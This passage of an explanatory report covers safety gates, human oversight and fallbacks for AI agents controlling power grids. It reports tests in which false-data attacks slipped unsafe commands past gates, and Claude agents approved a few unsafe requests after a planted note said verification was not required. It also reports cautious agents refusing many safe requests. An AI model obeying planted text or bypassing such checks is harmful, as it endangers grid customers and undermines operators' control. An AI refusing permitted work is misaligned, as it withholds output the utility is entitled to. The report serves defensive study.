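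Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set rather than from the output the plants reported. With the fix, adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through the independent-evidence gate and 78% through the estimator that included the meters. Most violations that still got past the new gate were small. For a utility that expects a well-informed attacker, 20% is the more relevant figure, though it covers only a fixed set of attack methods.

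*Agreement Is Not Assurance* is a single-author preprint based entirely on simulation. It covers one network as a series of snapshots, using Xia's own state estimator. The percentages could change a lot on another network. The main argument depends less on them, since a gate cannot correct a false measurement if all its other evidence comes from the same source.

### Does a careful agent still need a gate?

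Xia also tested whether language-model agents would check the evidence themselves. Three of Anthropic's Claude models could read meters, run the twin and try part of a request. Without a gate, none caused a voltage violation in 174 unsafe requests under attack, because they usually noticed that the meters disagreed with the estimate. A scripted program that trusted the estimate approved all 174.

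This result is better than Xia had predicted, but nothing forced the agents to be cautious. When given a planted note that verification was not required, Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, approved two unsafe requests out of 29, Sonnet 5.5 approved one, and Opus 5.5 approved none. Adding the checking rules to the prompt did not clearly help when network records were wrong. Across all the tests without those rules in the prompt, an enforced gate would have cut violations from eight to one.

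The agents also refused or reduced many safe requests. They released 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release, while the trusting program with the gate released 96%. A utility that relied on a cautious agent instead of a gate would waste more solar power and still be vulnerable to a planted note.

In a further trial, Xia offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. When use was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests each, they went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, differences that could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved, so forcing an agent to use it could not prevent them.

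The main reason to make the gate mandatory is that some agents don't check their commands. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, though it then released no solar power. A utility cannot know in advance whether its next model version will be as careful as the ones Xia tested, and in this trial the requirement reduced safe release by only 2 to 5 percentage points for careful agents.

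### Learned controllers and field trials

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. "Safe" reinforcement learning is also meant to keep the controller within limits, often during training. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) combines a penalty for voltage violations, which adjusts itself during training, with corrections based on human guidance. In its case studies, the controller kept voltage within limits better than the other learned controllers tested, and power losses stayed low. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration*, Selim, Zhao and colleagues used a simulated 123-bus network to train a controller to restart microgrids after a blackout. Violations stayed within the allowed rate in the load scenarios they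 tested.

A controller that has learned to avoid violations may still cause one in conditions it has never encountered. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) therefore adds a shield that simulates each action one step ahead. After a forced line outage on a small simulated grid, an ordinary learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps, and one with a shield lasted 158. A controller with both a shield and a restricted set of actions lasted all 200.

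However, the shield did not prevent overloads. With the ordinary controller, the peak line loading still averaged 114% of the rating, probably because the shield does nothing when it refuses an action, and doing nothing cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded. Malik's single-author preprint is weak evidence. It still contains drafting notes, and it describes one test grid as having 118 buses but only 59 lines, too few to connect them.

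The best field evidence is for an AI controller, not for a gate that checks commands. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes software that coordinates inverters and other devices to regulate voltage. The team first connected it to real inverters and a simulated grid, which showed how it handled late messages. They then tried it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, including a microgrid with a data center.

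The team ran the controller for one full day and left it off for another. Voltage at the site typically runs about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Two days are too few to separate the controller's effect from differences in weather and demand. The software respects equipment limits, but Sandia describes no separate gate that could veto its commands. There appears to be no published field trial of a runtime gate for a language-model agent on a utility's live network.

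### False refusals in an emergency

Refusing 22% of safe requests may be acceptable when the only consequence is some lost solar power. Nearly all of the refused requests would have ended close to the limit. Without the trial step, the gate refused 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those at least 0.75% away. In an emergency, operators need more options, but the gate would refuse more often because the grid is more likely to be near its limits.

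A gate should ideally refuse a command if the expected harm from approving it is greater than the expected harm from refusing it. If *C*_u is the cost of an unsafe command and *C*_r the cost of refusing a safe one, the gate should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds:

*p** = *C*_r / (*C*_r + *C*_u)

If an unsafe command would do 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the gate should refuse any command with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. That threshold rises to 50% if the two harms are equal, as they might be when a refusal could cause a blackout. These ratios are illustrative, and agreeing on real ones would be difficult, but the formula shows why one fixed threshold is unlikely to suit both calm weather and a storm.

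Rafy's rule can also block helpful commands once the grid is outside its limits. Suppose a line is at 130% of its rating and a command would bring it down to 110%. The predicted state is still unsafe, so the gate rejects the command and the line stays at 130%. The gate could have an emergency mode that approves any command that reduces the worst violation without creating a new one. Rafy's guarantee would then no longer hold, and an attacker who falsified measurements might be able to trigger the weaker rule.

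Critics of strict gates can reasonably argue that the operator should have the last word. An override, like those used with substation interlocks, allows this if there is time to judge the refused command. For events too fast for that, the utility has to choose the emergency rule beforehand.

### Commands that are safe one at a time

Three lines, each rated at 500 megawatts, together carry 600. Two agents simultaneously request to open different lines. The gate checks each request against the current state and calculates that the two remaining lines would carry 300 megawatts each. It approves both requests, which leaves the last line carrying 600 megawatts, 100 more than its rating.

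The gate can prevent this by handling one command at a time and waiting for new measurements before it checks the next. Reserving a single switch, as in select-before-operate, would not be enough, because the two agents are trying to operate different switches. IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* gives guidance on exclusive control among several parties, which a utility could extend to all lines that share a load. This adds delay, especially if dozens of agents share one queue.

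A sequence of actions can also use up the grid's spare capacity without breaking a limit. After one of the three lines opens, the other two carry 300 megawatts each and stay within their limits. If a fault then disconnects one, the last line is overloaded. Operators normally plan for the loss of any single line, but Rafy's gate judges only one action at a time and does not test for this. Malik's one-step shield can also miss an overload that develops later. Rafy and Malik both list longer sequences as future work.

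### Outdated network records

A gate's twin depends on records of how the network is connected, which are often wrong for distribution networks. These networks usually carry power on three conductors, called phases. If the records place a solar plant on the wrong phase, the twin predicts a voltage rise on the wrong conductor.

With this error and no attacker, the ordinary gate in Xia's study approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the independent-evidence gate approved 12%. The smart meters helped less because their phase labels came from the same faulty records. The trial step caught some errors, but it was sometimes too small to distinguish a wrong prediction from measurement noise. A larger step would reveal more but be more likely to break the limit itself.

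Bad-data tests caught other errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, but they blocked every request, including the safe ones, until somebody corrected the record. An operator who sees requests blocked repeatedly may conclude that the gate is faulty and switch it off, so the gate should show which check failed.

### Computing time

The calculation can take less than a millisecond. Rafy's gate typically needed 0.18 milliseconds for the 14-bus network, and Xia's check took about 0.2 milliseconds once the meter readings had arrived. But reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for a regulator that moves every ten minutes but too slow for frequency control.

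Testing for later faults takes more computing time. As an illustration, if one calculation on a large network took 10 milliseconds, checking the loss of each of 5,000 lines in turn would take 50 seconds for every command. Several computers could share the work, or the gate could test only the faults expected to be most dangerous, though it might then miss an important one.

Methods that work out every safe state in advance become impractical much sooner. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), one exact method does not scale beyond six continuous variables. With 50 values for each variable, six variables have about 16 billion combinations and seven have 780 billion. A power grid has far more than seven variables. Neural networks can approximate the safe states, and in that study they greatly reduced violations during training, but the utility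 would then be using one learned model to check another, without the formal guarantee.

### Who verifies the gate?

The flaw that let 87% of unsafe requests through was in a gate built to resist false data, and Xia found it only by attacking the gate. A utility should therefore have people who did not build the gate try to defeat it. The gate's ratings, records and software also need change control, because a wrong line rating can make the gate unsafe even if the AI has not changed.

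It is less clear who knows enough to do these checks. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller, while manufacturers may not want to reveal how theirs work. It discusses operating envelopes, limits on how much power a device may feed in or draw at a given time. With these limits, the operator has to verify only the envelope, and manufacturers can keep their controllers secret.

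This division of labor suits a solar plant or battery better than an agent that switches lines, because an envelope covers how much power a device exchanges with the grid but not how the grid is connected. The *Roadmap* also finds little research on how such filters would fit into existing power systems and markets. For switching, the utility still needs a twin of the whole affected network and is responsible for its accuracy. A vendor can supply the gate's software but usually won't know whether the conductor on a particular line matches the records.

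## Can human operators supervise AI in the control room?

A runtime gate can approve a harmful command when it relies on the same wrong data as the agent. An operator may have information that the gate and the agent lack, for example from a repair crew that has just phoned from the substation. Most utilities therefore want to keep a person in charge as well. How much protection this adds depends on what the person has to do and on the time and information available.

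### Approval, supervision and review

Specialists often distinguish three positions for the human, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop". A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance.

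On the suburban line, approval means regulator 14 stays where it is until an operator accepts the step. Under supervision, the regulator moves by itself, and the operator can stop it or move it back. With review alone, an engineer reads the list of steps the next morning and may tighten the limits.

Approval, supervision and review differ most when the operator is busy with something else. Under approval, the AI waits, which is usually harmless but can be dangerous if a line is already overloaded. Under supervision, the AI keeps acting, even if it is wrong. Review can only stop the AI from repeating a harmful action, so it suits small actions that the utility can easily reverse.

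CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or a second sensor to create points at which a person steps in. For AI that only advises, it suggests sending the recommendations through the utility's existing change procedure.

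The Optimizer described in Swissgrid's *Control Room* already works under supervision.

### What a certified operator is already responsible for

The US has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centers, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas of the grid, have final authority on reliability.

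NERC's standard PER-003 requires companies to staff the main real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Power plants and distribution companies must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. European transmission operators must also train and certify their control-room staff.

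These duties still apply when software suggests an action, so an operator who opens a line on an agent's advice is as responsible for getting it right as one who had the idea alone.

An AI agent cannot hold a certificate, but this doesn't settle whether it may act alone. Automatic generation control, conventional software that adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold frequency, has run for decades under certified operators who oversee it without approving each adjustment. An agent that chooses which line to open comes much closer to doing the operator's job. NERC does not appear to have defined the boundary between such automation and that job.

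### What an operator needs in order to refuse

An AI agent might recommend opening a line to relieve an overload elsewhere. To catch a mistake, the operator needs time, independent information, an understanding of the recommendation, the authority to refuse it, and no penalty for refusing. Installing an approval button does not guarantee any of these conditions.

| The operator needs | A real check | A button without it |
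| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Ten minutes to run a separate power-flow calculation | The request expires after 30 seconds, and 12 others are waiting |
| Independent information | Readings from instruments that the agent does not use | The screen repeats the agent's own estimate |
| Understanding | The predicted flows, the reason for the action and the next-best option | "Open line 2? Y/N" |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the action | The agent repeats the request until someone accepts |
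| No penalty | Managers treat a reasoned refusal as normal work | Refusing requires a written report, and managers rank shifts by acceptance rate |

Even with every fault in the right-hand column, the log would record that a certified operator approved the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a stricter test, called meaningful control. The system has to respond to human reasons, and its behavior must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Approval by someone who pressed "Y" without seeing the predicted flows does not meet the second requirement.

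The alarm-handling prototype in Kroposki's slides comes close to such a button. Its yes-or-no prompt to redispatch generation doesn't show how much generation would move or at which plants, though a finished product might.

Operators needed independent information long before AI. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room did not display the coolant level or the position of a relief valve that had stuck. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) calls these major design failures because they undermined the operators' ability to make accurate decisions. A grid operator who sees only a falsified state estimate is in a similar position. Xia's ordinary gate approved most unsafe requests when it relied on falsified estimates, and there is little reason to expect a person looking at the same numbers to do better.

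### Two hundred recommendations in a shift

A simple calculation shows how quickly approval becomes routine. All its inputs are illustrative. If an AI component makes 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, the operator has 720 / 200 = 3.6 minutes for each, with no breaks and no other work. If a share *u* of *N* recommendations is unsafe and the operator catches a share *c* of those, the number that gets through is

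missed = *N* · *u* · (1 − *c*)

With *u* at 1% and *c* at 80%, two recommendations per shift are unsafe and 0.4 get through on average. At two shifts a day, that makes 292 unsafe actions a year from one desk.

| Recommendations per shift | Minutes for each | Unsafe | Caught | Missed per shift | Missed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 3.6 | 1% | 80% | 0.4 | 292 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 1% | 50% | 1.0 | 730 |
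| 400 | 1.8 | 1% | 60% | 1.6 | 1,168 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 0.1% | 80% | 0.04 | 29 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2 | 146 |
| 20 | 36 | 1% | 95% | 0.01 | 7 |

In the fifth row, the operator approves everything, but fewer unsafe actions get through than in the first row because the AI is ten times better. A utility that improves its AI may therefore see fewer incidents and credit human approval, even though its operators have stopped checking.

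Operators also have less time per recommendation than the average during the busiest hours. If half of the 200 recommendations arrive during a two-hour storm, the operator has 1.2 minutes for each, just when a mistake would do the most harm.

If the operator in the first row also refuses 5% of the 198 safe recommendations, there will be about ten needless refusals per shift and 1.6 correct ones, so only about one refusal in seven will be right. A manager seeing these figures may well conclude that the operator is too cautious and press for fewer refusals, which would probably lower the catch rate too.

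A runtime gate that screens recommendations before they reach the operator reduces misses, but by an uncertain amount. If the gate blocks 90% of unsafe recommendations and its mistakes are unrelated to the operator's, the first row falls from 0.4 to 0.04 misses per shift. If the gate and the operator rely on the same measurements, they will tend to miss the same cases. At worst, the operator misses every unsafe recommendation the gate lets through, and the first row falls only to 0.2.

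### What experiments show about automation bias and alarms

It is unknown whether 80% is a realistic catch rate for grid operators. The main reason to doubt it is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies of non-AI systems, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, in which people overlooked problems the system had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice.

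The report also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Labeling data is very different from running a grid, but the finding about effort is useful to utilities. If operators can approve an AI suggestion with one key but must fill out a form to refuse it, a utility should expect too few refusals.

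*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in the result. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and similar studies that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it. Certified operators may therefore be less prone to this bias than crowd workers, although an operator with a queue of 200 recommendations also has a reason to work fast.

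The most detailed recent control-room experiment used a chemical plant simulator. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 participants into four groups of 23 and analyzed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. One group had only basic tools. The second also had a system that prioritized alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added AI support, which detected faults early and listed the steps to recover.

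Each participant handled three failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the two simpler ones, the AI group reacted faster and brought the plant back to normal sooner than the group that had the same tools but no AI. In the hardest, an overheating reactor set off a flood of alarms. The AI group acknowledged more alarms, but the study found no clear improvement in errors or outcomes. Prioritizing alarms did reduce errors in that scenario (p = 0.034).

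The AI thus helped least in the hardest case, and Kroposki's slides mark emergencies as the time when grid operators most need assistance. But with about 21 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The alarm prioritization result is also uncertain, because it was one of 31 tests in that comparison and one or two would look significant by chance. No scenario included deliberately wrong advice, so the study measures how useful AI support is, not whether people catch its mistakes. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a panel for a similar simulator that gives the operator the exact value to enter. This saves time but makes it much easier to accept the value than to check it.

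Students can be reasonable substitutes for operators for some purposes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator to validate the findings. Amazu and colleagues report no such follow-up, so their results are best used as a guide to what a utility should test with its own staff.

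Alarms also compete with AI recommendations for operators' attention. Kroposki's figure of 1,000 alarms an hour amounts to one every 3.6 seconds. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* studied operators during normal work and in simulated storms, cyberattacks and computer failures. Alarm sounds were present throughout, and operators could have connected them to the situation more quickly. The study recommends linking critical alarms visually to the relevant program or part of the network diagram, and testing whether each sound matches the urgency of its alarm, neither of which requires AI.

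### One operator and a grid recommender

There is little direct evidence from grid control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as being at an early stage. The closest experiment is a pilot with one participant at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which has a realistic copy of a utility control room.

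Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, gave this participant seven problems on a simulated 118-bus grid, each with and without advice from a neural network. The participant had to prevent violations that would occur if a line or transformer were lost. Under the simulated operating manual, the most urgent violations required action within 15 minutes.

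The participant took longer with the advice in four of the seven problems. In three of those four, the advised attempt came first, so unfamiliarity with the problem explains part of the delay. The participant also said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem unaided. The advice identified places by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name. It also often proposed disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every problem without disconnecting customers.

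Trust in the tool was lower than trust in the written procedures in most scenarios, even where the tool helped. In one scenario, the participant took longer with the tool's advice but reached a solution that required much smaller changes to the grid.

The participant made a mistake too in another problem, where they found a complete solution in the study program but left out one switching step on the live simulator, confident that fewer actions would be enough. Some violations remained as a result. One person's results can't establish how operators in general behave, but this mistake shows why a utility should put operators' commands through the same gate as the AI's.

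### How operators keep their skills

Operators who mostly approve recommendations get less practice at finding solutions themselves. Kroposki's slides describe an operator's decisions with a model from psychology, in which experts recognize a situation as similar to an earlier one and start from what worked then. If AI handles 95% of the cases, an operator who once resolved 40 overloads a month now resolves two, and builds up such experience far more slowly. (These figures are illustrative.)

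CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. The guidance cites no measurements of this loss, and measurements would be hard to obtain because operators may not discover the loss until they have to take over. The remedies are familiar and fairly cheap compared with the AI.

**Manual drills.** Operators can regularly work part of a shift with the recommender switched off. The utility will naturally schedule these drills for quiet hours, so they maintain routine skills but give little practice with emergencies.

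Simulator training covers emergencies. NERC already requires it for operators at certain companies responsible for the most important grid limits. A utility can also include deliberately unsafe AI recommendations in the simulator to measure how often its operators catch them. If they catch 80 out of 100, the true rate in the simulator is probably between about 72% and 88%. The rate may be lower on a real night shift, because people in a simulator expect to be tested.

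CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, temperature and vibration sensors, or their own senses. A control-room operator can compare a suspicious value with readings from a neighboring substation or phone someone on site.

Operators can check a recommendation more quickly when they can see the basis for it. CISA wants AI output to document how the system reached its decision, but says it is unclear whether current explanation techniques are good enough for OT. A language model's account of its own reasoning is particularly weak evidence because it can be fluent but false. It is more useful to show the measurements the AI used, the flows a conventional solver predicts, and at least one alternative. TenneT's GridOptions does part of this by offering operators several plans for relieving congestion.

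*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists further remedies against rubber-stamping. Operators can record their own judgment before they see the AI's, give a reason when they agree as well as when they refuse, and have some of their approvals audited. Each takes time. If an independent judgment takes ten minutes, an operator can make 72 in a 12-hour shift, not 200, so the utility has to reduce the number of recommendations or hire more people. The AI Act requires only that overseers of high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

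### Must a person approve every control action?

One argument for having a human approve every action is that current tools leave out some of the grid's limits. NESO found no switching optimizer that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. A recommendation can therefore keep equipment within its thermal limits and still make the grid unstable, so a person has to check the limits the software didn't consider.

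Some evidence also suggests that experts can tell when a model is likely to be wrong. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes a machine-learning algorithm trained on data from the eastern US grid. On average, confidence scores that drew on human experts predicted the model's behavior in ways its own scores could not. The article does not report how many experts took part or how large the improvement was, so it supports the principle more than any particular procedure.

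Requiring approval also causes little delay when there is plenty of time. If a utility plans tomorrow's switching this afternoon, an operator can spend half an hour checking the plan without holding up the work. Nobody yet knows how often AI agents choose harmful actions on a real grid, so it would be reckless to give up a check that is so easy to fit in. CISA notes that taking part in decisions also keeps operators trained.

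The opposing view is that people are too slow to respond to the fastest events, and that utilities accepted this long ago. Relays disconnect faulty lines without human approval. Engineers choose the settings in advance, when they have time to calculate and colleagues can check their work. This is probably a better use of human judgment than asking an operator to approve or reject an action at four in the morning. On this view, people should likewise set limits on what AI may do, watch the results and take over when necessary. Requiring approval for thousands of routine actions would only train operators to approve them without checking.

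One weakness of this argument is that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. Amazu and colleagues point out that long periods of monitoring leave operators out of touch with the plant until an alarm suddenly makes their role critical. Preset limits also cover only the dangers that engineers thought of.

The need for speed justifies letting relays and narrow, fast controllers act without human approval, but not a language-model agent that takes several seconds to decide which line to open. For most switching, the time saved by skipping approval has little value.

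Approval can also fail when operators have enough time to give it. Nordic balancing runs every 15 minutes, or 48 times in a 12-hour shift. An operator would have time to approve each run, but couldn't check by hand whether the program had picked the best bids across four countries. Limits on the total energy activated, and an alarm when frequency doesn't respond as expected, would provide more protection than approving every run.

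Each side is therefore right about different tasks.

| Task | Time available | Oversight that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnecting a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | Limits set beforehand, review afterwards |
| Activating balancing energy | Minutes, all day long | Limits and supervision |
| Moving a voltage regulator by one step | Ten minutes between steps | Limits and supervision, after a trial period with approval |
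| Relieving an overload by switching lines | Often 15 minutes or more | Approval, with a runtime gate |
| Planning tomorrow's maintenance switching | Hours | Approval after an independent study |
| Giving an AI component wider limits | Days or weeks | Approval by its owner and control-room staff |

The overload is the hardest case because 15 minutes is enough time for an operator to check one request carefully, but not five at once. The utility has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. Treating silence as consent would let the AI act without approval when operators are too busy to supervise it, but refusing by default could leave the line overloaded until a relay trips. A safer choice is to pass the request to a second operator after a few minutes and, if that person doesn't respond either, carry out a conventional action that engineers have already tested for that line.

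## What should happen when the AI fails or is cut off?

A utility also needs a tested substitute for when the AI crashes, loses its connection or sends bad commands. Switching the AI off stops the bad commands, but something still has to do its job because supply must keep matching demand.

Suppose an AI component is discharging 300 megawatts of batteries on an island, and an emergency button disconnects both the AI and the batteries. Frequency then starts to change at a rate of

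d*f*/d*t* = −*f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2 · *H* · *S*)

*f*₀ is the nominal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power, and *S* is the total rating of the running generators. *H* is how many seconds the generators could supply that rating from the kinetic energy of their spinning parts. If *f*₀ is 50 hertz, *S* is 3,000 megavolt-amperes and *H* is 4 seconds, frequency falls by about 0.6 hertz per second and would reach 49 hertz in under two seconds if nothing responded. The same loss would have little effect on the frequency of a grid a hundred times larger.

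On the island, pressing the button causes the damage, even if the AI was working perfectly. The button should remove the AI's authority but leave the batteries connected and put another controller in charge of them. In their joint guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's ACSC similarly advise utilities to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation.

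### Hold, follow a schedule or hand over

Equipment that loses its AI controller can do one of three things.

| Fallback | Safe when | Dangerous when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the last setting | Conditions change slowly and the last setting was sound | Load or sunshine is changing fast, or the last command caused the problem |
| Return to a preset schedule | The day resembles the one that engineers planned for, and the equipment moves gradually | The weather or the network differs from the plan |
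| Hand over to conventional control | Its sensors work and its settings are up to date | Nobody has maintained it, or it needs the connection that failed |

How long a setting can be held depends on the equipment. A generator can usually hold its output for several minutes while other plants correct small imbalances. A battery with 50 megawatt-hours left can discharge at 100 megawatts for only half an hour. Utilities can also combine the choices. For example, they could hold the setting for 30 seconds, then switch to conventional control, and use the schedule only if the local sensors also fail.

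The harm from a lost connection depends heavily on the controller's design. *Modeling and Control of Smart Standalone Microgrids within Cyber Physical System Frameworks* (2022) simulated the failure of one link. With a controller whose design ignored such failures, voltages oscillated and the system became unstable. A controller designed for the failure kept the system stable by rerouting the data. But in the simulations in *Coordinated Frequency and Voltage Regulation of Grid-Following and Grid-Forming Inverters* (2020), the inverters hardly reacted to losing a link, even though their settings stayed the same.

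A good fallback rule can also save money. In *Distributed Frequency Control in Power Grids Under Limited Communication* (2016), two failed links raised a simulated grid's operating cost by 58% under the original rule, but by only 9% when the affected nodes switched to a substitute rule. The controllers were conventional, so these figures don't carry over to AI. They do suggest that a utility should test each controller with its links cut rather than assume that losing them will be harmful or safe.

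### How the handover works

**Heartbeat and timeout.** The local controller first has to detect that the AI has failed or been cut off. The AI therefore sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals, and the controller takes over when the messages stop. *Fallback Strategies in Operation Control of Microgrids with Communication Failures* (2019) lists mundane causes of lost communication, such as software failures and people disconnecting a network interface by mistake.

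A short timeout detects failures quickly but also causes false alarms. If the AI sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and 1% of them get lost at random, a controller that reacts to one missing message will hand over control about 86 times a day. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, that falls to about three times a year. Real losses come in clusters, so the second figure will be higher in practice. The heartbeat should also carry the time of the latest measurement the model used, because a server can keep sending messages after its model has frozen.

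**Detection of bad outputs.** An AI component can stay connected and still be wrong. CISA advises utilities to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when outputs fall below safety or performance limits. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, distinguishes monitors that check for inputs unlike the training data from monitors that check for unsafe outputs. India has adopted the report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

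Simple limits on each input are unlikely to reveal every gap in the training data. The data may include hot days and windless days but no hot, windless day with a line out of service. The model's confidence is also unreliable, because it can be high when the model is wrong. The monitor also has to act while the equipment can still reach a safe state, because voltage or frequency may keep changing after the handover.

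**The switch that removes the AI's authority must work without the AI's cooperation.** It can be a physical contact or a rule in the local controller that rejects the AI's commands, and the AI should have no credentials to change it. If the switch loses power, it should cut off the AI and leave the conventional controller running. Any operator on shift should be able to use it without asking permission, since an unnecessary handover to a working fallback does little harm.

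**Bumpless transfer** means that the equipment doesn't jump when the old controller takes over. Many conventional controllers calculate their output *u* from the current error *e* and a stored term *I* that builds up over time:

*u* = *K* · *e* + *I*

*K* is a fixed gain, but *I* goes out of date while the controller is idle. A controller idle since morning might call for 150 megawatts from a generator that the AI was running at 200, and output would drop by 50 megawatts at once. To prevent this, the standby controller tracks the generator's actual output and sets *I* = *u* − *K* · *e* at the moment of transfer. Its first command then equals the present output, and it moves gradually from there.

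**Manual operation** is the last resort when the conventional controller fails too. It requires enough operators, as well as displays and communication links that don't depend on the AI. If 40 regulators lose automatic control and one operator spends three minutes on each, adjusting them all once takes two hours. That may be fast enough on a calm night but not while the weather is changing.

The AI should regain control in stages. It should repeat the shadow running and the period of human approval, and get its old authority back only after staff know why it failed. If control returns automatically, an intermittent connection can cause equipment to switch back and forth.

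### A storm front over the suburban line

In a hypothetical case, the AI controller on the suburban line has lowered the voltage regulator's setting to offset strong midday sun. At 13:00 the far end of the line is at 122 volts. A storm front then cuts solar output so fast that the voltage there would fall by nine volts in five minutes. At 13:01 the AI loses contact, and 30 seconds later the local controller has missed three heartbeats.

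| Fallback | Voltage at the far end |
| --- | --- |
| Hold the last position | Falls to 113 volts, below the 114-volt limit, until someone acts |
| Follow the schedule for a sunny afternoon | Also falls to 113 volts, because the schedule keeps the regulator low |
| Hand over to conventional control | Falls to about 116 volts, then returns to 118 shortly after 13:05 |

The conventional controller here is set to keep the voltage at or above 118 volts. It waits a minute after the voltage drops below that level, then raises it by 0.75 volts every ten seconds until it recovers. It begins at about 13:03 and needs seven steps.

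If the AI's limit of one step every ten minutes also applies to the conventional controller, the far end stays below 114 volts until 13:13 and doesn't get back to 118 volts until about 14:03. Limits meant for the AI should therefore stop applying when it loses authority.

The conventional controller often measures voltage only at the regulator and estimates the voltage at the far end of the line from the current, but solar panels along the line distort that estimate. Engineers therefore have to review its settings as customers add panels, even if the AI normally controls the regulator. If the same failure happened at three in the morning with steady demand, holding the regulator at its last position would be safe.

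The AI may also have sent a command to lower the voltage just before the link failed. If a network device stores the command and delivers it at 13:20, the regulator moves the wrong way. The gateway has to reject commands that are too old, and tokens that expire after five minutes already ensure that it does.

### Keeping protection separate

A protection system disconnects equipment when everything else, including the fallback, has failed. It can do this only if the failure that misled the AI has not also disabled the relays.

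Suppose, for illustration, that an AI controller makes one dangerous error a year and a relay misses one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, an error gets past the relay about once in 1,000 years. If 5% of the AI's errors come from a cause that also disables the relay, such as a fault in a shared voltage sensor, an error gets past the relay about once in 20 years. A better relay would hardly change the 20-year figure, because the shared cause would disable it too.

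To be independent of the AI, a protective relay needs its own sensors, logic, power supply and wiring to the breaker, and the AI must not have permission to change its settings. Separate devices alone are not enough, as Puerto Rico's blackout showed when relays on four healthy lines received the same false zeros. Full separation is expensive, and many substations share instruments between control and protection. Their utilities should at least know which sensors are shared and not count the relay as an independent check on errors from those sensors.

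### What functional-safety standards allow

CISA warns that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The words "such as" mean the warning may also cover other kinds of AI. CISA's reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent facts, but the guidance includes no failure rates.

Functional safety is the engineering of systems that people's safety depends on. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, assigns safety functions a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 2, a continuously operating function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At level 4, the limit is one per 100 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a function meets the level 2 limit, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one device. Testing alone can't justify a high level. The standard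 therefore relies heavily on how engineers specify and verify the design, but a learned model has no written rule for them to verify.

Other industries have the same difficulty. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railways do not currently use AI where a high integrity level is essential, such as in detecting obstacles on the track. Grid relays usually follow their own product standards, so IEC 61508 is more a benchmark than a requirement for them.

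TR 5469 is more permissive than CISA's sentence, though it informs engineers without setting requirements. It classifies AI by how directly the AI can affect the safety function. The grid examples below are illustrative.

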